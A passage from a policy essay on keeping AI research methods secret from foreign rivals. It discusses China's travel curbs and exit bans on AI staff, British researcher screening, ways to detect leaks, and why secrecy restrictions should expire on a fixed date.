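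Lohn wants Congress to demand assurances that AI developers can protect their technology before giving them energy, financial backing or relief from regulation. This would strengthen secrecy without a ban, and it avoids most of the constitutional trouble because a company could refuse the help. But nobody has worked out what such an assurance should contain when the thing to be protected is an idea rather than a file. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the government's role in securing algorithmic secrets among roughly 400 open research questions.

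China restricts travel by AI staff more than it restricts the publication of research. Top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials decide who needs approval based on people's importance to the country, not only their rank or employer. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that in September the authorities began to extend the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

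A separate regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) explains that the authorities may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. Working in a sensitive job or for a particular employer is not enough. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) notes that the regulation sets no time limit for these bans and that people may get no warning.

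China's immigration authority says the new exit-entry rules don't affect normal travel, according to the state-run Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). It is too early to know who is right, because that depends on how officials apply the rules.

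Beijing's choice makes some sense if the most valuable knowledge is tacit. DeepSeek can publish its methods while the engineers who remember the failed experiments stay in China. The drawback is that ambitious engineers may leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict.

Britain, an American ally, also screens people. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which dates from 2007, requires many foreign students and researchers to get clearance before they work in sensitive subjects, but it does not stop them from publishing.

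### Signs that a restriction has failed

One sign that withholding may be failing is that the rival's lag does not change. This test can help judge a whole policy, but it reveals almost nothing about a single secret. A training method that saves a third of the compute is worth about 1.8 months of lag if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Recent estimates of the lag in general ability range from about three to eight months, too wide a spread for an effect of that size to be detected. If American laboratories withheld nearly everything for two years and the gap still did not widen, that would be much stronger evidence of failure. An analyst would first have to account for changes in the rival's chip supply, which could make a failing policy look successful.

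If the same method appears abroad, the laboratory should work out whether it leaked, because a leak may mean that the rival has ongoing access. Laboratories can prepare by giving each team a copy of a document with small, harmless differences in arbitrary settings. If one copy's settings turn up in a foreign model, the laboratory knows which team to investigate. This works only when the foreign developer describes its model in enough detail to show those settings.

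The restriction should end once the rival's developers have published the method, because it then keeps the method only from researchers who haven't read their paper. If one Chinese company has the method but keeps it secret, there may still be a reason to withhold it from other Chinese companies.

Restrictions that outlast a secret's value are harder to notice because nothing draws attention to them. In recent years around 6,000 patent secrecy orders have been in force at any one time, most of them renewals. The CIA did not release First World War recipes for invisible ink until 2011. Officials risk nothing by renewing a restriction every year, but they may be blamed for a leak if they lift it too early.

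AI methods become obsolete quickly, so keeping them secret by default would soon leave laboratories guarding techniques that nobody wants. Each restriction should therefore expire on a fixed date unless someone shows that the method is still in use and that the rival still seems to lack it. Once a laboratory has replaced a method with a better one, it can publish the old one.
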